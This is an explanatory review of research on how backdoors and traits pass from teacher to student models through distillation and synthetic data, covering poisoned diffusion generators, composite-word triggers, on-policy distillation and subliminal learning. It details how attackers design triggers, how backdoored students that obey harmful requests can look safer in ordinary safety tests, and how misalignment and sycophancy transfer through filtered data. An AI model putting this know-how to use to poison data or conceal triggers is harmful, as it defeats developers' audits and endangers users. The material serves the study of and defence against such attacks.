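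*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Eidolon, which gives some pictures the wrong label. Its trigger in the prompt can be a common misspelling of a category name. If a developer generating training pictures mistypes "cat", the generator might draw a dog with a special pattern, and the developer's script files the picture under "cat". A classifier trained on these pictures learns that the pattern means "cat". Al Nahian and colleagues designed the pattern to survive the generator's compression and to make another model checking the labels usually accept the picture as a cat.

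The supplement to *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* shows that the attack's success depends strongly on the share of prompts containing the trigger. The researchers generated 10,000 pictures and trained a classifier on these and a small set of real ones. When 0.5 per cent of the prompts contained the trigger, giving around 50 poisoned pictures, the attack success rate was 50.26 per cent. It rose to 83.53 per cent at a share of 1 per cent, 94.21 per cent at 2 per cent and 99.66 per cent at 5 per cent.

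Most of the other experiments used the 5 per cent share, which seems high. Al Nahian and colleagues justify misspellings as triggers by citing research that people make 2.45 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words. That figure covers all mistakes in all words, while the attack needs particular misspellings of one category's name. A developer who generates prompts with a script might make none. The attack can also use correctly spelled words that are common in descriptions of the target category and rare elsewhere. In tests with such words, the attack's success rate ranged from 97.16 to 99.63 per cent across seven types of classifier, but again the researchers set how often the words appeared.

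Similar attacks may affect safety-critical systems. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) reports high attack success rates against classifiers trained on poisoned synthetic images, including images of Canadian and American road signs.

### What the attacker has to control

The four attacks differ in how much of the first model's training the attacker controls and how much the attacker has to guess about the next developer.

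| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker has to anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Virus Infection Attack | 2% of the teacher's fine-tuning examples | Phrases that will be common in the teacher's answers |
| Biased-Roots | 0.25% or 0.5% of the teacher's fine-tuning examples | Tasks that the student will learn, from a sample of its prompts |
| Data-Chain Backdoor | The whole image generator | A category that the developer will ask for |
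| Eidolon | The whole image generator | Misspellings or words that will appear in some prompts |

The language model attacks need the least access. A few dishonest contractors could supply the 25 or 50 examples for Biased-Roots, but they would also have to find out what the student model would learn. This is easiest when the developer takes prompts from a public dataset. The Virus Infection Attack doesn't require this information, but it needs more poison and leaves the payload visible.

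An attacker can control a whole generator by fine-tuning an open model and publishing the result under a new name. Lu and colleagues put the fine-tuning time for Stable Diffusion at about an hour. The attacker then has to persuade developers to download that version instead of the original.

Someone could publish a poisoned language model in the same way. Liang (2026) warns in *VIA*, a short summary of the Virus Infection Attack, that poison in an open base model could spread to every model distilled from it. That warning goes beyond the evidence, which comes from one 8-billion-weight model and prompts that resembled its training data. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments, poison transferred between Gemma and Qwen, which makes widespread transfer more plausible, although the attacker had seen some of the student's prompts.

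## When does a hidden backdoor pass from teacher to student?

Ordinary backdoors seldom reach the student, but some do. The outcome depends on whether the trigger or its parts occur in the prompt set, whether the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities or only its text, and which of the two models generates the answers.

A high attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor has passed from teacher to student. A student that helps with every harmful request, with or without the trigger, would also score highly. Researchers therefore also measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. The gap between the two rates shows how much the behaviour depends on the trigger.

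### Triggers made of common words

A backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't survive distillation because the student learns nothing about the trigger, but a common trigger would activate the backdoor often enough to expose it. De Muri and colleagues avoided both problems with a composite trigger of three words that are each common in the expected prompts but rarely occur together. In their trigger for Alpaca, each word appears in between 3,792 and 5,425 of the 52,000 prompts, and all three appear together in only 128.

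The attacker trains the teacher on poisoned examples that contain all three trigger words, scattered through the prompt, and on clean examples that contain none. Because the words appear only alongside the planted behaviour, even one of them makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce it. This increase is usually too small to change what the teacher writes, but probability distillation exposes the student to it across thousands of prompts.

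A calculation with made-up numbers shows how small increases could combine. Suppose the planted behaviour is answering in French, the odds of a French answer are normally 1 to 10,000, and each of the three trigger words multiplies those odds by 30. One word then gives a probability of 0.3 per cent, two words about 8 per cent and all three about 73 per cent. A student that learned the effect of each word separately would have the whole backdoor without seeing the full trigger.

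De Muri and colleagues tested a backdoor that made models answer in French. The teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, answered in French to 92.1 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. After distillation on Alpaca, a student with 3 billion parameters did so for 62.8 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 1.9 per cent of prompts without it.

A backdoor for obeying harmful requests was harder to pass on. It worked 99.0 per cent of the time in the teacher and 23.9 per cent in the student. Without the trigger, the student obeyed 1.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with about 10 per cent for a student of a clean teacher, so the backdoored student would have looked safer in an ordinary safety test.

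The 128 prompts with the full trigger could have caused the transfer on their own. To check, De Muri and colleagues removed every prompt containing any of the three trigger words, then put back those with all three, then those with two, and finally those with one. Most of the effect came from the prompts with only one, probably because there were so many of them.

The results varied between model families. The backdoor that triggered French answers passed from Qwen to Qwen, from Llama 2 to Llama 2 and from Llama 2 to Mistral, with success rates of 49.7 to 68.6 per cent in the students. For harmful requests, only the Llama 2 student had a clear backdoor. It obeyed 25.3 per cent of them with the trigger and 5.1 per cent without. The Mistral student obeyed about 21 per cent either way, so it had become less safe in general but had not learned the trigger.

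To build such a trigger, an attacker has to guess which prompts the developer will use. When De Muri and colleagues chose the words for Alpaca but distilled on other datasets, the French backdoor succeeded 50.2 per cent of the time with coding prompts, 13.4 per cent with real ChatGPT conversations and 10.6 per cent with maths problems. An attacker can plan for several datasets at once, but this can weaken the backdoor on the original one. Adding words from the conversations and the coding prompts raised the success rate for harmful requests from 7.8 to 59.9 per cent when the developer used the conversations, but lowered it from 23.9 to 16.9 per cent on Alpaca.

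The attacker also needs far more control over the teacher than in the data poisoning attacks on language models. The French teacher trained on 10,000 poisoned examples and at most 40,000 clean ones, so the attacker would have to build and publish the model. De Muri and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of poisoned data would be enough.

### Triggers already present in ordinary images

With image classifiers, an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary pictures already contain. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, search a collection of photographs for a feature that many of them share, such as a similar patch of pixels in the bottom right corner or a similar coarse pattern of light and dark. The attacker takes the 3 or 5 per cent of training images that best match the feature and changes their labels to a target category, leaving the pictures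 untouched.

A teacher trained on these labels learns to associate the feature with the target category. When a developer runs clean photographs through the teacher, some happen to contain the feature, and the student learns the same association from the teacher's outputs for those photographs. The attacker can then use the backdoor by copying the feature into any other picture.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with four earlier attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The earlier attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of test images in the teachers but less than 1 per cent in the students. Lee and colleagues' backdoors succeeded on 94.83 to 98.96 per cent of test images in the students, with rates above 96 per cent in three of the four tests.

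The choice of distillation images still mattered. The backdoors survived when the student learned from a different photo collection or from a 50-category subset of ImageNet that included the target category. When the 50 categories didn't include the target, the success rate was zero. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the student no longer seeing pictures that showed the connection.

This kind of backdoor is less well hidden than one with an artificial trigger, because it makes the teacher mislabel ordinary photographs. The larger teacher's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.74 to 74.62 per cent with one version of the backdoor and to 73.12 per cent with the other. A developer without a clean model for comparison might attribute the drop to normal differences between models.

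### Text or probabilities

In their tests of refusal backdoors, Mansurov and colleagues varied only the form in which students saw a teacher's answers to 3,000 questions. Each student learned either from the written answers or from the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in those answers.

With a composite trigger like De Muri and colleagues', students trained on text alone refused at most 3.0 per cent of triggered prompts. Among students trained with the probabilities, a Qwen model the same size as its teacher refused 69.0 per cent and a smaller one refused 19.0 per cent. The corresponding Gemma models refused 85.5 and 56.5 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but all four students refused more often when trained with the probabilities than on text alone.

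In the same study, a teacher fine-tuned on difficult science questions did pass on some of its advantage through written answers to unrelated prompts. A small Qwen student's score on the science test rose from 26.26 to 31.31 per cent, a gain of only about ten questions out of 198. The score didn't rise when the teacher lacked the fine-tuning. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's outputs broadly, whereas a backdoor leaves them almost unchanged until the trigger appears.

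A backdoor can pass to a student through the teacher's text when the prompts contain the trigger, because the teacher then writes out the planted behaviour. When Sumit and colleagues included 150 triggered prompts, Qwen students that trained only on the teacher's text refused 62 per cent of triggered prompts in testing. Students that also trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 95 per cent.

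### Who writes the answers

*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation passed on a backdoor more strongly than the other methods. This may be surprising, because the student writes the answers itself. It never trains on a harmful answer from the teacher, and a clean student would rarely write one.

The experiments used four teacher-student pairs of Llama and Qwen models, with teachers of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The teachers helped with harmful requests when the prompt contained an uncommon trigger word. Each student trained for one pass over about 10,000 prompts. When about 50 of those prompts (0.5 per cent) contained the trigger, the students' attack success rates ranged from 31.7 to 71.7 per cent.

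Fu and colleagues then compared methods at an exposure of 2 per cent, or about 200 triggered prompts. The teacher and student started from the same Llama model with 3 billion weights.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Success with trigger | Same behaviour without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Text distillation | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Probability distillation | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% |
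| Probability distillation with the on-policy training objective | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The last row is the most informative comparison because its method measures the difference between teacher and student with the same formula as on-policy distillation, but applies it to fixed answers from the teacher. The 36-point difference in success therefore comes from training on the student's own answers.

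The published percentages are consistent with only 40 test requests per run, and the on-policy success rate had a spread of about 9 points. This much noise is unlikely to explain all of on-policy distillation's lead, but the 5-point difference between text and probabilities is too small to rely on.

One possible explanation is that the student occasionally wrote a harmful answer by chance and the teacher's high probabilities then reinforced it. Fu and colleagues tested this by deleting every harmful answer the student wrote during training and applying the teacher's probabilities only to the rest. The attack success rate still rose with exposure in much the same way.

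A refusal can carry the backdoor because the teacher gives it a low probability when the trigger is present. Suppose that, on a triggered request, the student begins a refusal 95 per cent of the time and the teacher only 10 per cent. The correction to the refusal is

$$\log(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.25,$$

so training makes refusing less likely and other answers, including harmful ones, more likely. Fu and colleagues also compared the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which means that even words the student never wrote received a correction.

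In a further test, they removed the information that distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones. They paired each triggered prompt with a clean prompt of the same meaning and took the teacher's log-probabilities for both, $\ell_T$ and $\ell_C$. The student then trained towards the average,

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_T + \ell_C),$$

rescaled so that the probabilities added up to 1. For example, if the teacher complies with probability 90 per cent when the trigger is present and 10 per cent when it is absent, the student's target becomes 50 per cent in both cases. With this change, the gap between triggered and clean prompts fell almost to zero.

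This result is close to inevitable, because a student can't learn a distinction that its training targets don't contain. But it does rule out the triggered prompts alone as the cause of the behaviour. Another version kept the size of the teacher's difference but reversed its direction in half of the pairs. The gap shrank again, and in some models it reversed. The student therefore needed the teacher's probabilities to shift in a consistent direction when the trigger appeared.

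The method also passed on backdoors unrelated to safety. At 2 per cent exposure, a backdoor that reversed the labels of positive reviews succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in all four students, and one that made the models write like pirates succeeded 69 to 77 per cent of the time. An attacker would have to supply both the teacher and the triggered prompts, perhaps by publishing a dataset to go with the model. Fu and colleagues also propose a defence that replaces suspicious teacher probabilities with those for a reworded prompt.

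### Longer training and different model sizes

How well on-policy distillation passes on a backdoor depends on more than exposure. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused harmful requests very reliably unless a trigger was present. They trained the students on 1,000 clean prompts plus a small number of triggered ones.

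With 30 triggered prompts, the attack success rate reached about 67 per cent when teacher and student were both Qwen models with 3 billion weights, and about 50 per cent when both had 7 billion. In the two pairs where the teacher was larger than the student, the rates were near zero with 30 triggered prompts but rose to about 98 and 52 per cent with 100.

Longer training could make up for low exposure. In a 3-billion-parameter student with only 10 triggered prompts, the backdoor's success rate was near zero after eight passes through the data but about 67 per cent after sixteen. In a smaller student of the same teacher, with 30 triggered prompts, it rose from near zero to about 81 per cent over the same period. A developer who tested either student only after eight passes and then kept training would have missed the backdoor.

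Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to scoring only the 16 tokens to which the student gave the highest probability at each position. A token to which the teacher gave a high probability got no direct correction until it entered that group. As training went on, the two models' likely tokens overlapped more, and the attack success rate rose with the overlap. This weak correction for unlikely tokens, which Song and Zheng describe, delayed the backdoor but did not reliably stop it.

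It may also explain why Fu and colleagues, who scored every token in the vocabulary, saw strong transfer between models of different sizes after a single pass. But the two studies also used different teachers, triggers and training settings, so this is only one possible reason.

Meanwhile, Luo and colleagues' student models became safer on harmful requests that lacked the trigger. In the same-size tests, they gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of these requests. A standard safety test would have shown an improvement, as it would have for De Muri and colleagues' student.

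### Does the student learn the same trigger?

A student can learn a planted behaviour without learning exactly what triggers it. For example, if a teacher refuses whenever a prompt contains a certain two-letter string, the student might refuse whenever a prompt contains any odd string. To identify such students, Sumit and colleagues measure selectivity, the refusal rate with the real trigger minus the average refusal rate with six control strings.

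In one test, the trigger appeared at random positions in the prompts. The Qwen teachers refused 96 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 51 per cent of those with a control string, so their selectivity was $0.96 - 0.51 = 0.45$. Their students refused 16 per cent with the trigger and 19 per cent with the control string, so their selectivity was $0.16 - 0.19 = -0.03$. The students refused 12 per cent of prompts with no added string. They had learned a mild tendency to refuse, but not the trigger.

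A student's backdoor can also be more selective than its teacher's. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the Qwen teachers refused 99.5 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 99.0 per cent of those with control strings, so they were reacting to almost any odd ending. Their students refused 95.0 per cent of prompts with the trigger but only 43.7 per cent of those with control strings. Teachers and students would have looked nearly identical if only attack success had been measured.

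### What the teacher adds

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same 3,000 prompts. The 2,850 clean prompts had human-written answers, and the 150 triggered ones had the fixed refusal. The table compares these students' selectivity with that of the distilled students.

| Student | Position of the trigger | With teacher | Without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | End | 0.513 | 0.013 |
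| Llama, 1 billion | End | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | End | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Random | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Random | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | Random | 0.537 | 0.098 |

When the trigger was always at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone as they did with a teacher. A fixed position probably makes the signal consistent enough for a small model to learn without a teacher. When the position varied, the teacher clearly helped both students.

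This control shows that once the refusals are in the dataset, the student may need nothing more from the teacher. A developer who checks the teacher but accepts poisoned question-and-answer pairs from elsewhere is therefore still at risk. A backdoored teacher is still harmful, because in normal distillation it produces the 150 refusals, whereas a clean teacher would have answered those prompts properly.

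The Qwen students needed the teacher to learn the backdoor even when the trigger was at the end, but they mostly needed its text. Students trained on only the teacher's text reached a selectivity of 0.398, compared with 0.013 without a teacher. Both datasets had the same refusals for the triggered prompts, so the improvement must have come from the answers to the clean ones. Sumit and colleagues suggest that answers from a related model are easier to learn than human writing, which leaves a small student more capacity for the poisoned examples. They didn't test this directly, but if they are right, replacing human answers with synthetic ones could make the same poison more effective.

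The student's data also determined where in a prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of prompts still refused 44 to 89 per cent of prompts when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent with the trigger in the middle, but 85 to 88 per cent with it at the end. An auditor who tested the trigger only in the middle would have found little sign of the backdoor in the students.

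### Why the studies seem to disagree

Text distillation gave a success rate of 56.7 per cent in Fu and colleagues' experiment but passed on almost nothing in Mansurov and colleagues'. The students' different exposure to the backdoor explains most of this gap. Fu and colleagues' prompt set included about 200 triggered requests, and their teachers answered at least 85 per cent of such requests harmfully in tests, so the student's training text would have contained many examples of the backdoored behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues added no triggered prompts. Sumit and colleagues got both outcomes in one set-up by changing the number of triggered prompts, which supports this explanation.

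Exposure to the trigger can't explain why results differ for rare triggers in probability distillation. De Muri and colleagues found success rates below 6 per cent in students, and Sumit and colleagues found almost no selectivity when the prompts lacked the trigger. But in Mansurov and colleagues' tests, a Gemma student refused 46 per cent of prompts with a random number and 41.5 per cent of those with a made-up word, although neither trigger was likely to occur in its training prompts.

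Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted refusals. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal, while Mansurov and colleagues had another model judge whether an answer was a refusal in any wording. When Mansurov and colleagues looked for the exact sentence instead, every student scored zero, including the one that refused 85.5 per cent of triggered prompts. Sumit and colleagues could therefore have missed a weak backdoor in their students.

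Mansurov and colleagues didn't test control strings, so their students may have learned to refuse any prompt with a strange insertion. Some students' stated reason for refusing was that the trigger looked like a typing error or invalid code, which fits this explanation. A selectivity test would show whether it is correct. De Muri and colleagues' lower rates may also reflect the behaviour they chose, since a safety-trained student probably learns refusal more readily than compliance with harmful requests.

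*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a clearer exception to the rule that the trigger or its parts must appear in the prompts. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a female name, and the students trained only on number sequences the teacher had generated. Teacher and student started from the same Qwen model. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities, 90,000 sequences were enough to pass on the backdoor. Training on the text alone required a dataset 50 times larger. The student then answered in French for up to 17.0 per cent of prompts with female names, and for none with male names or no name.

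## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

Yes, though the evidence is strongest for simple traits and closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student's training data included neither the prompt nor any mention of owls, but the student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

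### The original experiments

Student models based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version of the paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. Students whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answers 12 per cent of the time, so training on numbers alone did not produce the higher rate.

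The strict filter rejected 23 to 38 per cent of the number data, according to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), whose *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed a similar trait through ten generations. Cloud and colleagues then cut each dataset to 10,000 examples so that every student trained on the same amount.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher was misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and its students gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The effect also appeared when students trained on worked solutions to maths problems, filtered to keep only correct solutions with no visible misalignment. Students of aligned teachers stayed aligned.

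A filter can miss traces of a trait, so Cloud and colleagues searched the data for them. Language models could not reliably detect them, and the researchers saw none when they read many examples themselves.

Changing the student's base model, the model that fine-tuning starts from, gave better evidence that the numbers had no hidden meaning. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not those built on Qwen2.5. If a love of owls could be read from the numbers, any capable model might have picked it up. Transfer also occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved weights. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore gives the condition as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

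### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On some input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

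$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap is a square, so it cannot be negative, and the step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the two models had different starting weights, their matrices would differ and the overlap could be negative.

Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student trained only to copy some of the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. It learned to recognise digits without training on pictures of digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

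The theorem allows the overlap to be zero, in which case nothing is passed on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested this with a planted error. They trained networks to classify both digits and clothes, then trained the teachers further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The students copied only the teachers' scores for digits. Students with a convolutional design, the usual one for images, didn't pick up the swap at all. In a narrow network of a simpler design, the student swapped the labels about 0.41 times as often as the teacher, and wider networks passed on less. Students picked up the error only to the extent that it had also altered the teachers' digit scores.

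The theorem also describes a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the overlap is not guaranteed to stay positive once the student has left the shared starting point. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened when the teacher had moved too far from that point.

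The theorem also differs from the owl experiment in that it applies directly only to teachers that acquired their trait through training. The owl-loving teacher got its trait from a prompt, which doesn't change a model's weights, so it had exactly the same weights as the untrained student, and $\Delta$ was zero.

### Where the signal is in the data

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of another. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal state has only a few thousand dimensions, so it cannot adjust every token's probability independently. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher model that favors owls will write "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learns to do the same will become more likely to say "owl".

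Zur and colleagues tested the entanglement between numbers and animals without any training. When they told a Qwen model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would choose the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1 to 90 per cent. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals, and for most animals the entangled numbers were unusually common in the teacher's data. When the researchers stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5 per cent, the success rate for owls fell from 60 to about 28 per cent, so rare tokens carried part of the signal but not all of it.

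*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests this more directly with a preference for a digit. The researchers changed the output weights through which the student would express the preference. When those weights did not overlap with the weights for related number tokens, none of the preference transferred.

Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi's team traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. For example, after the same list, an owl-loving teacher might continue with 384 and a cat-loving one with 391. Ignoring these tokens during training eliminated the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*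 (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) partly confirms this. The researchers ranked tokens by their influence on the student. When they trained only on the top 10 per cent, leaving out divergence tokens, the trait did not transfer. However, divergence tokens explained the results less well for the OLMo model.

Both ideas can be true, since divergence tokens identify where the signal is and entanglement may explain why it affects the student. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that "entangled" can mean several things. For instance, two tokens might rise and fall together in a model's outputs without the internal state behind one controlling the other.

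What carries the trait may also differ between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. In earlier tests on larger models, shuffling the numbers between answers had removed most of the transfer.

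### What the student learns

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar vector.

They calculated the vector by comparing the model's average activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. When they removed that vector from a prompted teacher, its numbers transmitted almost none of the trait, while adding the vector to an unprompted model caused its numbers to transmit it. In the student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

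This helps explain how meaningless data can transmit a preference. The cat vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways unrelated to cats. The filter removes the talk of cats and leaves the shifted numbers. The student learns the vector because it helps predict those numbers, and so acquires the preference for cats.

It also helps close the gap in the theorem, because adding a fixed vector to a model's activations has the same effect as a small change to its weights. A prompted teacher therefore behaves roughly like one changed by training.

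Blank and colleagues could predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the ones that a steering vector could make the model prefer, with a correlation of 0.75. Preferences for the four animals on which steering had no effect never transferred.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared this account with entanglement. They measured how much each of 30 teacher traits made each of 30 possible answers more likely, then tested which measures predicted these effects. Across 12 settings, the effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with the transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. Two measures based on entangled tokens predicted it much less well, with correlations of −0.13 to 0.44. Those two measures used only individual numbers, so they would miss any signal in the order of a sequence.

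A single steering vector doesn't account for everything the student learns. In *Beyond Owls*, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no prompt could bring out. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text learned part of the skill. On inputs within the training range, the student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and the best steering vector explained 39 per cent. Outside that range, the student's predictions still explained 29 per cent, but the vector explained only 11 per cent.

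### Does it need low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices with 64,000 numbers in total and adds their product to the original matrix. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

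Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In their tests, transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, peaked in between, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, and reported that transfer required an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

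Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that both conclusions depended on the settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, or step size, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly.

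The amount of data also made a big difference. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student trained at rank 1. With 500,000 sequences, the trait transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning.

The sequences had to differ from one another. At high ranks, students that trained on the same 10,000 examples 40 times acquired less of the trait than students that saw 25,800 examples twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but that with more examples it becomes easier to learn what produced them, including the hidden preference. With enough unique data, the trait also passed to students trained with an ordinary optimiser.

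Two other studies also show that traits can transfer without LoRA. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning and no adaptive optimiser. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats generated more pictures of cats than the original model did.

Subliminal learning is therefore not purely a LoRA artefact, but full fine-tuning needs far more data to produce it, at least for number sequences. Feng and colleagues reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait while keeping the student's answers coherent, so a developer who chose the learning rate for other reasons might see a weaker trait.

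### Can it cross between base models?

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation, in which the teacher need not write anything. They propose that the log-probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$ (a standing instruction to the model) is approximately a product of two vectors:

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \psi(p, r) \cdot \phi(s).$$

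One vector describes the training example, and the other describes the behaviour the system prompt asks for. Most examples are not about the behaviour, but each still has a slight positive or negative association with it. Selecting many examples with positive associations can therefore produce the behaviour.

Aden-Ali and colleagues scored pairs of answers in existing preference data by how much a system prompt increased the teacher model's relative preference for the better answer. They kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained student models on them without the system prompt. In one test, the system prompt asked for answers in Spanish, and the student learned to give them from a dataset that contained no Spanish answers.

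Small associations add up because they all point the same way. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each selected example pushes the student 0.05 units towards Spanish on average, with random variation of about 1 unit. The push is almost undetectable in a single example, but over 10,000 examples it adds up to 500 units, while the random variation comes to only about 100.

These effects crossed between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and misalignment also crossed between families through selected preference data. Each student showed more of the chosen trait than it did after training on a random selection. Vo and colleagues report that Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute Cloud and colleagues' failures with other base models partly to the use of number data. This is plausible, because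 two models trained on similar text should broadly agree on what an ordinary sentence suggests but have no reason to agree on what a number such as 087 suggests.

The log-linear account fits well with the steering-vector account, since both treat a behaviour as a direction that many small effects can add up to. The two accounts differ on what other models can learn from the data. Blank and colleagues attribute the signal in number data to quirks of one model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further, arguing that teacher and student must share their starting weights.

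Tang and colleagues tested that requirement with small models whose training histories they could compare. The table shows how often a student trained on a teacher's numbers gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
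| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, this happened more often than chance would predict, so a shared start is not necessary. But transfer was usually much weaker without one. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues likewise found only weak transfer between base models.

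On-policy distillation narrowed the gap between teachers that share the student's base model and teachers that don't. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher with the student's own base did.

The signal was less hidden here because the teacher's probabilities still included animal names, even though the students' text contained no animals. In tests that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing those names nearly eliminated transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. *Phantom Transfer* also reports transfer between model families through filtered answers to ordinary instructions, but Feng and colleagues note that later work found faint hints of the preference in the text.

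### What this means for poison

A dataset can have an infection rate of zero and still change the student, so deleting every visible payload doesn't guarantee a clean model.

The attacker does need some control over how well the teacher and student match. One option is to fine-tune a popular open model and publish its outputs, in the hope that developers will use them to train the same base model. This is plausible because many developers start from the same few open models. A developer's own models may also share a base, so an unwanted trait could spread between them without an attacker. The other option is to use data that affects both models in similar ways, such as selected preference data. The attacker could then use human-written text and would only have to choose which examples to include.

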